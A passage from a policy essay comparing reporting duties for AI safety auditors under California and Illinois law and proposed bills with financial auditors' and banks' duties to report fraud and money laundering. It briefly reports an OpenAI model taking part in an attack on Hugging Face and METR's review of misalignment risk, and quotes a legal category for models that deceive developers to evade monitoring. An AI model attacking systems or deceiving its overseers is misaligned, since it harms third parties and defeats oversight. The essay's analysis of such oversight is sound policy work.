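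Covered employees can report much earlier than the incident rules require. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred and the danger is not imminent. In the opening example, a company safety engineer who saw the same test results could take them to California's attorney general. If the company fired her and she showed that her report contributed to the decision, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. The outside auditor probably lacks this protection, despite having the same evidence.

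Illinois gives even employees less protection. Its act rules out private lawsuits brought under it and does not list retaliation among the offences that carry a civil penalty, although the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies.

### Embedded evaluators under the ASSURE Act

A California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, AB 1, would revise SB 53 to require companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research to accept state-chosen evaluators inside the company, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Having the state choose the evaluators would take away the developer's power to choose who examines it, a weakness that a referral duty does not address. The experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat also took the choice of auditor away from the companies being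 audited.

The summary lists no reporting duty for evaluators. The new deadlines apply to developers, who would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Evaluators assigned by the state would presumably report to it in some way, but not necessarily within hours. If the final law left urgent reports entirely to the developer, an evaluator who disagreed with the developer's managers about a dangerous result would have no duty to report it urgently herself.

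The bill would at least let California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a developer disclose information about one. Now the office can review a report and forward it to other authorities, and the attorney general can sue for penalties, but SB 53 does not let either of them halt a model.

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Justice is a co-sponsor of AB 1 and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. The bill would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which would bring in more developers. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects the legislature to fix technical problems in it, so the rules for evaluators may well change.

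### Auditors whom companies have let in voluntarily

Outside auditors have gained their most extensive access through agreements rather than laws. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work on site. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

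The comparison to a resident bank examiner fits the METR staff's access much better than their reporting line. An examiner works for the government, whereas METR is a private organization working inside the company at its invitation.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. A request is weaker than a power to impose a delay, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree.

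A right to publish can partly substitute for permission to disclose, because officials can read published reports. METR, for example, could publish a warning that a company wanted to suppress. But a published report would probably omit the details of a dangerous capability, since they could also help an attacker. The assessor's contract would determine whether she could give officials the full evidence in confidence, and no state AI law would require her to do so.

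The newest promise is the least specific. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also promised an internal safety-monitoring team and a timetable for technical controls by the same date, and minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By then they would also aim to have an independent committee of the company's own board meet to review compliance. None of these dated commitments sets a deadline for the auditors to finish their work or requires them to tell the government about a danger.

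### Whether an auditor could establish that a danger is imminent

A referral duty assumes that an auditor can recognise an imminent catastrophe. A review METR published on 20 October 2026 raises doubts about this. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

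METR's conclusion would not have triggered a duty like the one in the FRONTIER Act, which requires the auditor to determine that an imminent catastrophic risk exists. It would not have reassured an official much either. Requiring a referral whenever an auditor could not confidently rule out a catastrophe would not solve the problem, because METR would then have had to refer a company whose risk it believed to be low. Other developers' auditors would probably have had to do the same, and the Commerce Department would have received many referrals with little indication of which were urgent.

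METR's reason for its best guess also makes it difficult to time a referral. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, that assurance weakens as capabilities improve, and there may be no particular test result that marks when it stops being true. The review appeared about three months after the date to which Anthropic's claim applied. METR was not working to an emergency deadline, but the interval suggests that most of the delay in a referral could come before the auditor reaches a judgement and the 72 hours begin.

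Access to unredacted evidence clearly helped METR. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An Illinois official who received only a redacted audit report might miss such evidence.

A dangerous capability is easier to establish than misalignment. An auditor can repeatedly test whether a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, but not whether anyone is planning to use that help next week. Intelligence and police agencies are more likely to know that, so the auditor and the government may each be unable to establish imminence alone. This is a reason to let auditors share worrying results before they are certain, but current state law doesn't protect auditors who do this.

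There are also few people who could make these judgements. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules on competence and independence to limit the number of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience. A developer could comply with the law by hiring an auditor who is good at checking documents but would not recognise an alarming test result.

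### The Hugging Face incident as a test of the thresholds

An attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, made the news in July 2026. At least one OpenAI model took part, and METR later investigated. OpenAI was in a position to know about its model, Hugging Face about the attack on its systems, and METR about whatever its investigation could reconstruct. According to Bauer-Kahan, much of what the public knows about the loss-of-control incidents of that period comes from AI companies' voluntary reports.

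LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. Reporting deadlines depend on who knew what on which day, so a regulator who suspected a late report would need evidence of this and could not count on those laws to have preserved it.

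Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force. If the attack was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether the attack met the law's threshold. The definition explains why, since it covers only four situations:

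- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

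Two of these situations require an injury, so an attack that damages only computer systems does not qualify as either. The natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materializes only if a single incident seriously harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one company could fall far below both thresholds, even if a model carried it out without human supervision.

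The remaining category is deception, which would depend on whether the model deceived OpenAI, not on how badly it treated Hugging Face. A model that openly attacked another company while its developer's monitoring worked normally would not qualify. The definition also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. A test of hacking ability would not necessarily fall within that exclusion, because a model can be asked to hack without being tested for deceiving its developer. Even if the model did deceive OpenAI, the incident would count only if the model's behaviour also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably doubt whether it had to report, and under the law it is the first to decide.

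The same attack in 2027 would raise the same doubt in Illinois, which has copied the four situations and only shortened the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. AB 1 would change the definition itself. Bauer-Kahan says it would extend reporting to the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Changing the definition matters more than shortening the deadline, since a deadline has no effect on a company that does not think it has had an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which are likely to become more frequent as capabilities improve.

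Suppose the FRONTIER Act had been in force and OpenAI had employed a licensed verifier. Before the attack, the verifier would have had to refer the model only if its own assessment had shown inadequate mitigation and an imminent catastrophic risk. After the attack, it would have had strong new evidence of what a model could do in a cyberattack. It would still have needed to judge whether the model could cause catastrophic damage, perhaps to a hospital network or a power grid, and whether that risk outweighed the model's benefits.

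The outcome would then depend on how "imminent" is read, which is unresolved. On a broad reading, a verifier that found a material risk of a much larger attack at any time would have had to refer it. On a narrow reading, the verifier could have decided that no disaster was close and kept the matter for its ordinary report. The outcome would also depend on OpenAI's response, since restricting the model might remove the danger before the verifier reached a conclusion.

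METR's investigation would probably not have triggered the duty on its own. The federal clause applies to what a licensed verifier finds in its work under the bill, and an investigator brought in after an incident need not be one. Establishing the facts can also be expensive. An article on the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An auditor with 72 hours and a smaller budget could struggle to do similar work without the client's help.

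An OpenAI safety employee had the clearest legal route to the government in July 2026. Under SB 53, she could have reported to the state attorney general or a federal authority if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. She did not need to show that the attack fitted any of the four situations, and OpenAI could not lawfully have punished her for reporting.

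## Financial auditors who find fraud or a failing bank

For about thirty years, outside auditors in finance have had the referral duty that AI auditors lack. The rules differ most on whether the auditor tells the client first. In the United States, the auditor of a public company must raise the problem with the company's managers and directors before anything reaches the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Bank auditors in Britain and the European Union report directly to the bank's supervisor, while South African auditors must write to a regulator before they notify the client.

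### Section 10A, from the auditor to the SEC

Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in December 1995. The same reforms made it harder for defrauded investors to hold companies and their accountants responsible, as Representative John Dingell later complained on the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' website.

The duty begins when an auditor comes across information that an illegal act has occurred or may have occurred, even if the act seems to have no material effect on the accounts. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1* then sets out these steps:

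1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells the managers as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit, knows about it.
3. The auditor reports to the whole board if she concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that senior managers have not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and that this failure will probably force her to qualify her audit report or resign.
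4. The company has one business day after the board receives this report to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor does not receive the copy in time, she has one more business day to send her own report to the SEC. She may resign at this point, but she must still send the report, so she cannot protect herself by leaving quietly.

Suppose an auditor finds that a company has recorded sales that never took place, and the managers refuse to correct the accounts. If the board receives her report on a Monday, the company must tell the SEC by Tuesday. If it doesn't, she must do so by Wednesday. But the section sets no fixed deadline for the earlier steps, so weeks or months could pass while the company's lawyers investigate and the managers promise to fix the problem.

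Section 10A also protects the auditor better than the FRONTIER Act would. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against an audit firm over any finding, conclusion or statement in the report it sends to the SEC under the section. The firm does not have to show that the finding was correct. A similar sentence in the FRONTIER Act would protect an auditor from a developer that sues over lost revenue after a mistaken referral.

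The protection covers only reports that the auditor sends at the last step, after the board has failed to pass the matter on, which gives auditors more reason to report to the client first. An auditor who distrusts the directors and goes to the SEC early cannot count on it, though other whistleblower rules might help her.

The SEC can impose civil penalties on a firm that wilfully fails to send the report, and on anyone else who caused the failure. These penalties apply only to the last step. An auditor who never concludes that the managers have failed to act never has to write to the board, and so never faces the penalties. The FRONTIER Act has much the same weakness, because its 72-hour deadline runs from the auditor's own determination.

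### Why the SEC hears so little

By 15 May 2003, more than seven years after the duty took effect, the SEC had received 29 reports. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the audit office of Congress, traced what happened to them. Ten of the companies were under active investigation and eight had faced SEC action. The SEC had closed the other 11 cases without formal action because, for example, the company had gone out of business, had very few assets or had fixed the problem to the SEC's satisfaction.

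So 18 of the 29 reports concerned companies that the SEC considered worth pursuing. Few reporting systems do as well, probably because section 10A filters out weak suspicions before they reach the government. Banks' reports of suspected money laundering go to the authorities with far less filtering, and many of them are not worth pursuing.

The number of reports has stayed low. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) gives an average of about five a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in total. A federal agency normally needs approval to collect information from the public, but the SEC let its approval for these reports expire in 2021. According to the SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025), it did so because fewer than ten reports a year do not legally count as a collection of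 information.

Figures in the 2003 review suggest that the SEC got little of its information this way. Its enforcement division had handled about 600 cases in its previous fiscal year, and nearly 140 of them (about 23%) involved accounting or auditing. Many of these would not have met all the conditions in section 10A, but the SEC was still finding most accounting problems through other sources, including news stories, letters and referrals from stock exchanges.

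Regulators and accountants explained the low number differently. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main body, thought boards usually took timely action once an auditor raised a problem, so no report was necessary. SEC officials accepted that this happened, but also thought some auditors decided a report was not required. According to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000), the AICPA rejected all of the SEC's explanations except that companies resolved the problem.

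The SEC had some evidence for its view. By the end of 1999 it had received only six reports and had identified seven other cases in which an auditor might have been required to report. It concluded that four of the seven showed no sign of illegal acts that required a report, and the other three became active enforcement cases. Three possible failures next to six reports is not reassuring, but the numbers are too small for a firm estimate of how often auditors failed to report.

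Dingell, who had asked for the reviews, called the figures "abysmal", which may be too harsh. The SEC's 2025 statement argues that the duty gives auditors additional leverage to make managers correct illegal acts and adjust their accounts. Many managers will presumably give way if an auditor can tell them that she will otherwise have to write to the board, which will then have one business day to tell the SEC. In those cases the duty has worked without producing a report. But auditors who avoid difficult conclusions would also produce few reports, so a low count is consistent with either explanation.

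Enforcement may have contributed to an increase in reporting. The SEC brought its first actions against auditors under section 10A on 31 October 2000 and had brought seven by May 2003. Six had settled, five with auditors accepting suspensions of between one and ten years and the sixth with monetary penalties. Reports averaged about one and a half a year up to the end of 1999 and nearly seven a year after that. Enron and WorldCom also collapsed in the later period, which gave auditors other reasons to be careful, so the whole increase cannot be credited to the SEC's cases.

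Section 10A's one-day deadlines got notice to the SEC only a few days sooner than existing rules did. Public companies already had to disclose an auditor's resignation, and in 2003 they had five business days to do it. The Section 10A notice was more detailed, but it came at the end of a process that could already have lasted months. That delay is tolerable for most accounting fraud, since a court can order compensation later. Section 10A would be a poor template for the AI auditor in the opening example, whose client is already using the model she fears.

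### BCCI and the direct duty of bank auditors

A bank's supervisor has less time than a securities regulator, because depositors may lose their money while the bank's directors are still discussing the problem. The British rule lets the auditor go directly to the supervisor. It resulted from the collapse of BCCI, most of whose worldwide operations closed on 5 July 1991.

The Bank of England, which then supervised British banks, moved to close BCCI after a June 1991 report by BCCI's auditors, Price Waterhouse, revealed the fraud, according to a statement to the Lords in Hansard (1992). The Bank had commissioned the report itself, so an auditor's duty to volunteer information would not have been needed to produce this decisive disclosure.

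Lord Justice Bingham's inquiry, in passages reprinted by The Independent, concluded that the Bank of England had not pursued the truth about BCCI with the rigour that BCCI's market reputation justified. It had relied on Price Waterhouse "to an excessive extent", although it could not delegate its duty to supervise. An authority that depends on private auditors may stop investigating for itself, and a mandatory referral duty could encourage that habit. The Commerce Department would run the same risk if it licensed a few AI auditors and then waited for them to report problems.

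The decision was difficult even with good information. According to another extract in The Independent, every course open to the Bank in the final phase risked losses, and none offered a quick and complete solution. The Bank chose closure because it had a statutory duty to protect British depositors. An official deciding whether to suspend a widely used AI model might face a similar choice, with the added difficulty that the FRONTIER Act does not require a decision.

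Bingham nonetheless recommended turning the right into a duty, and the government accepted this in October 1992. According to The Independent, accounting bodies supported the idea in principle. American auditors, by contrast, later fought hard against a different extension of their responsibilities.

The Banking Act 1987 gave auditors the right to report and let the Treasury turn that right into a duty, without a new act of Parliament, if the profession's own rules on reporting were unsatisfactory. The Treasury used this power in *The Accountants (Banking Act 1987) Regulations 1994*, which begin with the finding that accountants had no satisfactory rules specifying when to communicate with the Bank. Legislators who are reluctant to impose a duty on AI auditors at once could similarly give them a right to report and let a regulator make it a duty later.

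The government had published a draft of the duty in March 1993. Under the draft, auditors would have to report any information they believed relevant to whether a bank still met the conditions for its authorisation, according to Hansard (1993). An auditor would therefore have to report that a bank was running out of money, even if the bank had broken no law.

The European Union followed with Directive 95/26/EC in June 1995, often called the post-BCCI directive. It required member states to make the auditors of banks, insurers and investment firms report promptly to the supervisor any fact likely to:

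- amount to a material breach of the laws governing the firm's authorisation or business;
- affect the firm's ability to continue functioning;
- lead the auditor to refuse to certify the accounts or to express reservations about them.

An auditor who reported in good faith broke no duty of confidentiality and incurred no liability. Article 12 of the EU's 2014 Audit Regulation contains a very similar list for public-interest entities, a category that includes banks, insurers and listed companies. For banks, the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 also requires the auditor to inform the bank's management at the same time as the supervisor, unless there are compelling reasons not to.

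Britain's current rule covers auditors of firms authorised under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Better Regulation's *Regulation 2 Circumstances in which an auditor is to communicate* requires them to report what they learn as auditors if, among other conditions, they reasonably believe that the firm may have breached a regulatory requirement in a way that may be of material significance to the regulator, that it may not continue to meet the conditions for its licence, or that it may cease to be a going concern. They must also report if they cannot give the usual opinion that the accounts are sound.

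The duty under section 10A applies only if the auditor concludes that a material illegal act is likely and that managers have failed to remedy it. A British auditor must report if she reasonably believes that a significant breach may have occurred. She doesn't have to give the directors a chance to respond first, and under British auditing standards she should not warn them if the matter casts doubt on their integrity.

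In August 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, applied this lower threshold when it fined the accounting firm PwC £15 million. PwC had audited the 2016 accounts of London Capital & Finance, a company that sold high-risk bonds to the public. During the audit, a senior figure at the company behaved aggressively towards PwC's staff, who also received misleading information and came to suspect fraud. PwC eventually satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate and signed them, but it never told the FCA about its suspicions. The company collapsed in January 2019.

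PwC had done extra work and resolved its doubts about the accounts. The FCA said this was no defence, because the duty to report arose when PwC first formed its suspicion. Under a rule like the FRONTIER Act's, where the duty arises only once the auditor reaches a settled conclusion, PwC would probably not have been liable. The case also shows the weakness of the British system, since the FCA had never fined an audit firm before and fined PwC more than five years after investors lost their money.

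### Telling the regulator first in South Africa, and the police in the Netherlands

Section 45 of South Africa's Auditing Profession Act 2005 reverses the American order by requiring auditors to report to the regulator first. An auditor who has reason to believe that a "reportable irregularity" has taken place must send a written report without delay to the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA). A reportable irregularity is an unlawful act or omission by a person responsible for managing the client. It must also be fraudulent, have caused or be likely to cause material financial loss, or materially breach a duty owed to the client.

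The auditor then has three days to notify the client's board. Within 30 days of the original report, she must discuss the matter with the directors, let them respond and send IRBA a second report in which she states that there was no irregularity, that it has stopped and the client has taken adequate steps, or that it is continuing. Failing to report is an offence punishable by up to ten years in prison.

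The client gets nearly the same chance to explain or fix the problem as under section 10A. But a regulator already has the auditor's account, so neither the managers nor the auditor can quietly drop the matter, and nobody has to judge beforehand whether the directors can be trusted.

South Africa's IRBA receives hundreds of initial reports in a typical year, compared with about five at the SEC, even though South Africa's economy is much smaller. Part of the gap exists because the South African duty applies to audits of private companies as well as listed ones. But the order of the steps must also matter. South African auditors report many problems that an American board would fix before the SEC heard of them, then report a month later that the client has fixed them.

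A weakness is that the reports go to IRBA, which regulates auditors and has no general power over their clients. IRBA passes the details to the appropriate regulator when the auditor concludes in the second report that the irregularity is continuing. The body that can stop the conduct may have to wait up to a month for them, which would defeat the purpose of a rule about imminent catastrophe. An AI version would have to send the first report to whoever can act on it.

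A Dutch auditor who reasonably suspects fraud that is material to a client's accounts must report it to the national police unless the client promptly investigates and takes adequate measures. The auditor can therefore credibly threaten to report a client that does not act. Police can investigate people whom a financial regulator might only fine, but they are a less obvious choice to receive reports about a dangerous AI model that nobody has yet used to commit a crime.

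| Rule | What sets off the report to the authority | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|
| United States, section 10A | A likely illegal act, material to the accounts, that managers have not remedied | Managers and audit committee, then the board |
| Britain, regulated financial firms | Reasonable belief in a possible significant breach, or in a threat to the firm's licence or survival | The auditor need not tell the client first |
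| European Union, banks | A fact likely to be a material breach, threaten the bank's functioning or prevent a clean audit opinion | Supervisor and management together, with exceptions |
| South Africa | Reason to believe that managers have committed a serious unlawful act | The auditors' regulator |
| Netherlands | Reasonable suspicion of material fraud that the client has not dealt with | The client |

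Reporting to the client first has advantages. The managers may know a fact that explains an alarming result, and they can often stop the harm faster than a government can. An AI developer could switch off a dangerous feature within an hour, before the Secretary of Commerce had read the referral. Telling the client first also keeps managers talking openly with auditors, who depend on them for information.

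The main argument against it is that a dishonest client can use the time to hide evidence or pressure the auditor. At an AI company, staff could alter the model or delete test logs before an official saw them. An honest client can also cause delay, as in the opening example, where the managers sincerely read the tests differently. A rule like section 10A would have the auditor wait to see whether their response was "timely and appropriate" while people kept using the model.

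The rule for EU banks seems best suited to an AI emergency. Telling the developer and the government at the same time lets the developer start repairs immediately without giving it control over the referral, and the exception lets the auditor not warn the developer if a warning would be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act already permits this approach, since it neither requires nor forbids a warning. A legislature that wanted to make it standard practice would have to put it in the law.

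### What the accountants' code adds

The ethics code that IESBA revised in 2016 also has the auditor raise the matter with the client first, but it permits the final step rather than requiring it. If the managers' response is inadequate, the auditor must decide whether to do more, such as telling an authority or resigning. The test is whether a reasonable and informed third party, knowing what she knew, would probably conclude that she had acted appropriately in the public interest.

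Under a less familiar part of the code, an auditor who resigns over a client's lawbreaking must give the facts to the proposed successor on request. Unless the law forbids it, she must do so even if the client refuses permission. This makes it harder for a client to escape scrutiny by changing auditors. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state AI laws contain such a rule, and one would be easy to add in a market with so few qualified auditors.

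The code's exception for emergencies lets the auditor go straight to an authority, but only when a breach of law is "imminent", so the auditor has to identify a law that the client is about to break.

For a bank or a factory this is often possible, but an AI developer may be able to release a very dangerous model without breaking any law. The exception would not apply then. The June draft of the Great American AI Act had the same defect.

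### Whether auditors can judge the law

Auditors often object that duties of this kind require them to decide legal questions. They argued this most forcefully against a proposal from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for audits of American public companies. Board member Thompson supported a change, pointing out in *Statement on Proposed Amendments to PCAOB Auditing Standards* that the PCAOB's standard on clients' illegal acts goes back to 1988.

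The old standard separates laws that directly determine amounts in the accounts, such as tax law, from laws that affect them only indirectly, for instance through a fine, such as workplace safety and environmental laws. It presumes that auditors lack a sufficient basis for recognising possible violations of the indirect group, according to Sidley's *PCAOB Closes Comment Period on Proposal to Expand Auditor Responsibility* (2023). An AI safety law would fall into this group.

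In June 2023 the PCAOB proposed to end the distinction. Auditors would have to identify the laws that could reasonably have a material effect on the accounts if broken, look for information suggesting that the company had broken them, and evaluate and communicate what they found. The PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Standard* (2023) presented this as better protection for investors against harm from lawbreaking.

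Two of the five board members, both accountants, voted against the proposal. Duane DesParte objected in a PCAOB statement that it would require legal expertise "well beyond the auditor's core competency". Large companies must obey federal, state, local and foreign laws on subjects from privacy to mergers, and DesParte expected audit firms to need lawyers in many of these fields. Christina Ho argued in a separate PCAOB statement that auditors could not identify the important laws without first listing every law that applied to the company, which even its managers did not have to do. Ho also feared that the cost would drive out smaller audit firms.

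The audit profession objected more to the breadth of the search than to its subject. In its comment letter, the Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents audit firms, repeated DesParte's worries about cost and scope but also wrote that auditors supported enhancing their responsibilities regarding clients' lawbreaking. The Center's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) recommended giving priority to projects on the same subject.

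By then the PCAOB had abandoned the 2023 version. In November 2024 a spokesperson announced that the board would take no further action on it that year, the journalist Soyoung Ho reported in *PCAOB Sets Aside Noncompliance With Laws and Regulations for Now* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported that new leaders dropped nearly all of the board's pending projects in May 2026. In June they asked the public whether to revive some of them. The subject has since returned to the board's agenda. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page describes a more cautious project to modernise the old standard and possibly align it with section 10A. Staff are still developing a plan for the project.

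The objection is strong against a duty to search for every kind of lawbreaking, but much weaker against a duty to report what an auditor has already found. British ministers made this distinction in 1994, and the FRONTIER Act makes it too.

Under Section 10A, the auditor must still make a legal judgement about whether an illegal act is likely, and an auditor who is unsure may spend weeks consulting lawyers. The British rule reduces this problem by requiring only a reasonable belief that a breach may have occurred and leaving the legal question to the regulator. An older standard from the FRC, which sets British auditing standards, applied a similar test of whether there was reasonable cause to believe that a matter "is or may be of material significance to the regulator", which an auditor can judge without knowing how a court would rule.

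The triggers that concern a bank's survival avoid the difficulty more completely, because accountants are trained to judge whether a bank can pay its debts. The FRONTIER Act is meant to do the same for AI by having evaluators judge a model's danger. An evaluator is well placed to judge whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. But the bill's cost-benefit test also requires her to judge the model's benefits, and neither accountants nor AI evaluators have any special expertise in that.

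## Suspicious activity reports and the problem of over-reporting

The SEC gets about five reports a year from auditors under section 10A. The U.S. Treasury gets 4.8 million a year from banks and other financial firms, which must report customers they suspect of money laundering (disguising the origin of criminal money, or moving funds to pay for crimes such as terrorism). Banks must report at a much lower level of suspicion than auditors. A bank can also be fined very heavily for failing to report a criminal customer, but faces no penalty for reporting an innocent one. By 2005, American officials were worried that this encouraged defensive reporting, in which banks pass on weak suspicions to protect themselves.

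### What banks must report and whom they may not tell

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money. It normally has 30 days to file. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the country's financial intelligence unit, a Treasury bureau that collects such reports and makes them available to investigators. Banks also file a routine report on every cash transaction above $10,000, which requires no judgement. Launderers avoid the routine report by splitting up their deposits, so the law also requires reports based on suspicion and deliberately leaves "suspicious" vague.

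Britain extends the duty to accountants, lawyers, estate agents and others, with an exception for legally privileged information. American lawyers and accountants mostly have no such duty. According to AAT Comment, a publication for accounting technicians, people in Britain's regulated sector must report knowledge or suspicion to a unit inside the National Crime Agency. English courts have held that a more than fanciful possibility is enough for suspicion. Someone who fails to report can go to prison for up to five years.

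Both countries forbid the reporter to tell the customer about the report, an offence the British call tipping off, because a warned customer could move the money or destroy records. Section 10A does the reverse and requires that the client be told first. The ban also stops a bank from openly raising its suspicion with a customer who may have an innocent explanation. Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader, was once the subject of a mistaken report. A ban on tipping off would suit most AI referrals badly because it would delay the developer's repairs.

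A British reporter can also ask the agency for a "defence against money laundering" before completing a suspicious transaction. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and if it does not answer, the reporter may go ahead. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) counts 57,666 of these requests in the year to March 2025, about one for every 15 reports. The deadline makes officials decide quickly on the reports that need a decision. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent deadline, and the Secretary of Commerce may leave a referral unanswered.

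### How many reports there are and how many get used

Suspicious activity reports in the United States rose from 4.3 million in the 2022 fiscal year to 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). British numbers were steadier, at 866,616 in the year to March 2025 compared with 872,048 the year before. Banks sent most of the British reports. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* shows that the banking sector sent 725,382 reports through the agency's new online portal, accountancy 6,058 and the legal sector 3,392.

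Neither government publishes the share of reports that lead to any action. FinCEN mostly measures the share of investigations that draw on reports. In 88.6% of the criminal cases that the Internal Revenue Service opened in 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one bank filing, though this includes the routine cash reports. Only 11.7% of the agency's investigations began with a filing, and nearly nine out of ten of those began with a suspicious activity report.

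FinCEN's figures for the FBI give a rough lower bound on the share of useful reports. The subjects of five FBI programmes, including organized crime and terrorism, appeared in about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the total. The true share must be higher, because 464 agencies can search the database directly. Europol estimated in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10% of reports further. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group, found that law enforcement had followed up about 4% of reports at the median bank.

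A report that nobody opens when it arrives may still help years later, when a name comes up. Investigators searched FinCEN's data nearly 64 million times in 2025. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that reports helped deny criminals £230.4 million in the year ending 2023, 36% of all assets denied. But an archive that helps years later is of little use against an imminent catastrophe, when somebody has to read the right report within days.

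American regulators are now trying to reduce the pressure to file. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that they need not report a transaction merely because it falls near the $10,000 limit, or document every decision not to report. Most of the agencies proposed new rules in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The Federal Reserve's version would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated or technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Banks would then have less reason to fear being penalized for missing one bad customer.

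### Takáts's model of crying wolf

The reforms follow a line of reasoning that the economist Előd Takáts set out formally. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed how more reports can mean less information. The model in Takáts's 2006 draft of the same paper has one bank, one government and one transaction:

1. The transaction may be laundering, with a probability below one half.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it sees a sign of high or low suspicion, which is right more often than not but never certain.
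3. The bank decides whether to report, which costs it some staff time. A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only whether the bank has reported.
4. The government decides how hard to investigate. It puts more effort into reported transactions if the reports tell it something.
5. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent transaction.

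Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank then finds 18% of transactions suspicious. Half of those are laundering, compared with only 1.2% of the rest. Suppose also that monitoring costs the bank $50, a report costs $100, and the government's best level of investigation uncovers 82% of reported laundering and 2% of unreported laundering.

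With these numbers, Takáts's formulas imply that the bank monitors transactions and reports only the suspicious ones if the fine is between about $38,000 and $410,000. Below that range, the bank saves money by not monitoring. Above it, the bank reports every transaction, because even for an innocent-looking one the expected fine for not reporting exceeds the $100 cost of a report. The government then knows no more than if the bank had reported nothing, so the government has to spread its effort evenly, and the share of laundering it prosecutes drops from 74% to 16%.

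Sixteen percent is also the share it would prosecute if the bank did no monitoring. The highest fines leave society worse off than no fines, because the bank pays for monitoring and reports that don't raise that share.

Takáts concluded that governments could lower the fines, or promise a period without fines to banks that have a good reporting record. They could also charge a fee for each report, because every weak report makes the others less useful and the bank that files it does not bear the harm. The government could return the fees to the industry, so that banks would lose little overall but would still consider carefully whether to file each report. Cheaper reporting makes over-reporting worse, so the fee may need to rise if technology cuts the cost of a report.

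A surprising conclusion is that fines for failing to report should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. If laundering does more damage, the government will investigate more, including transactions that nobody reported. A bank that doesn't report is then more likely to get caught, so the old fine becomes excessive.

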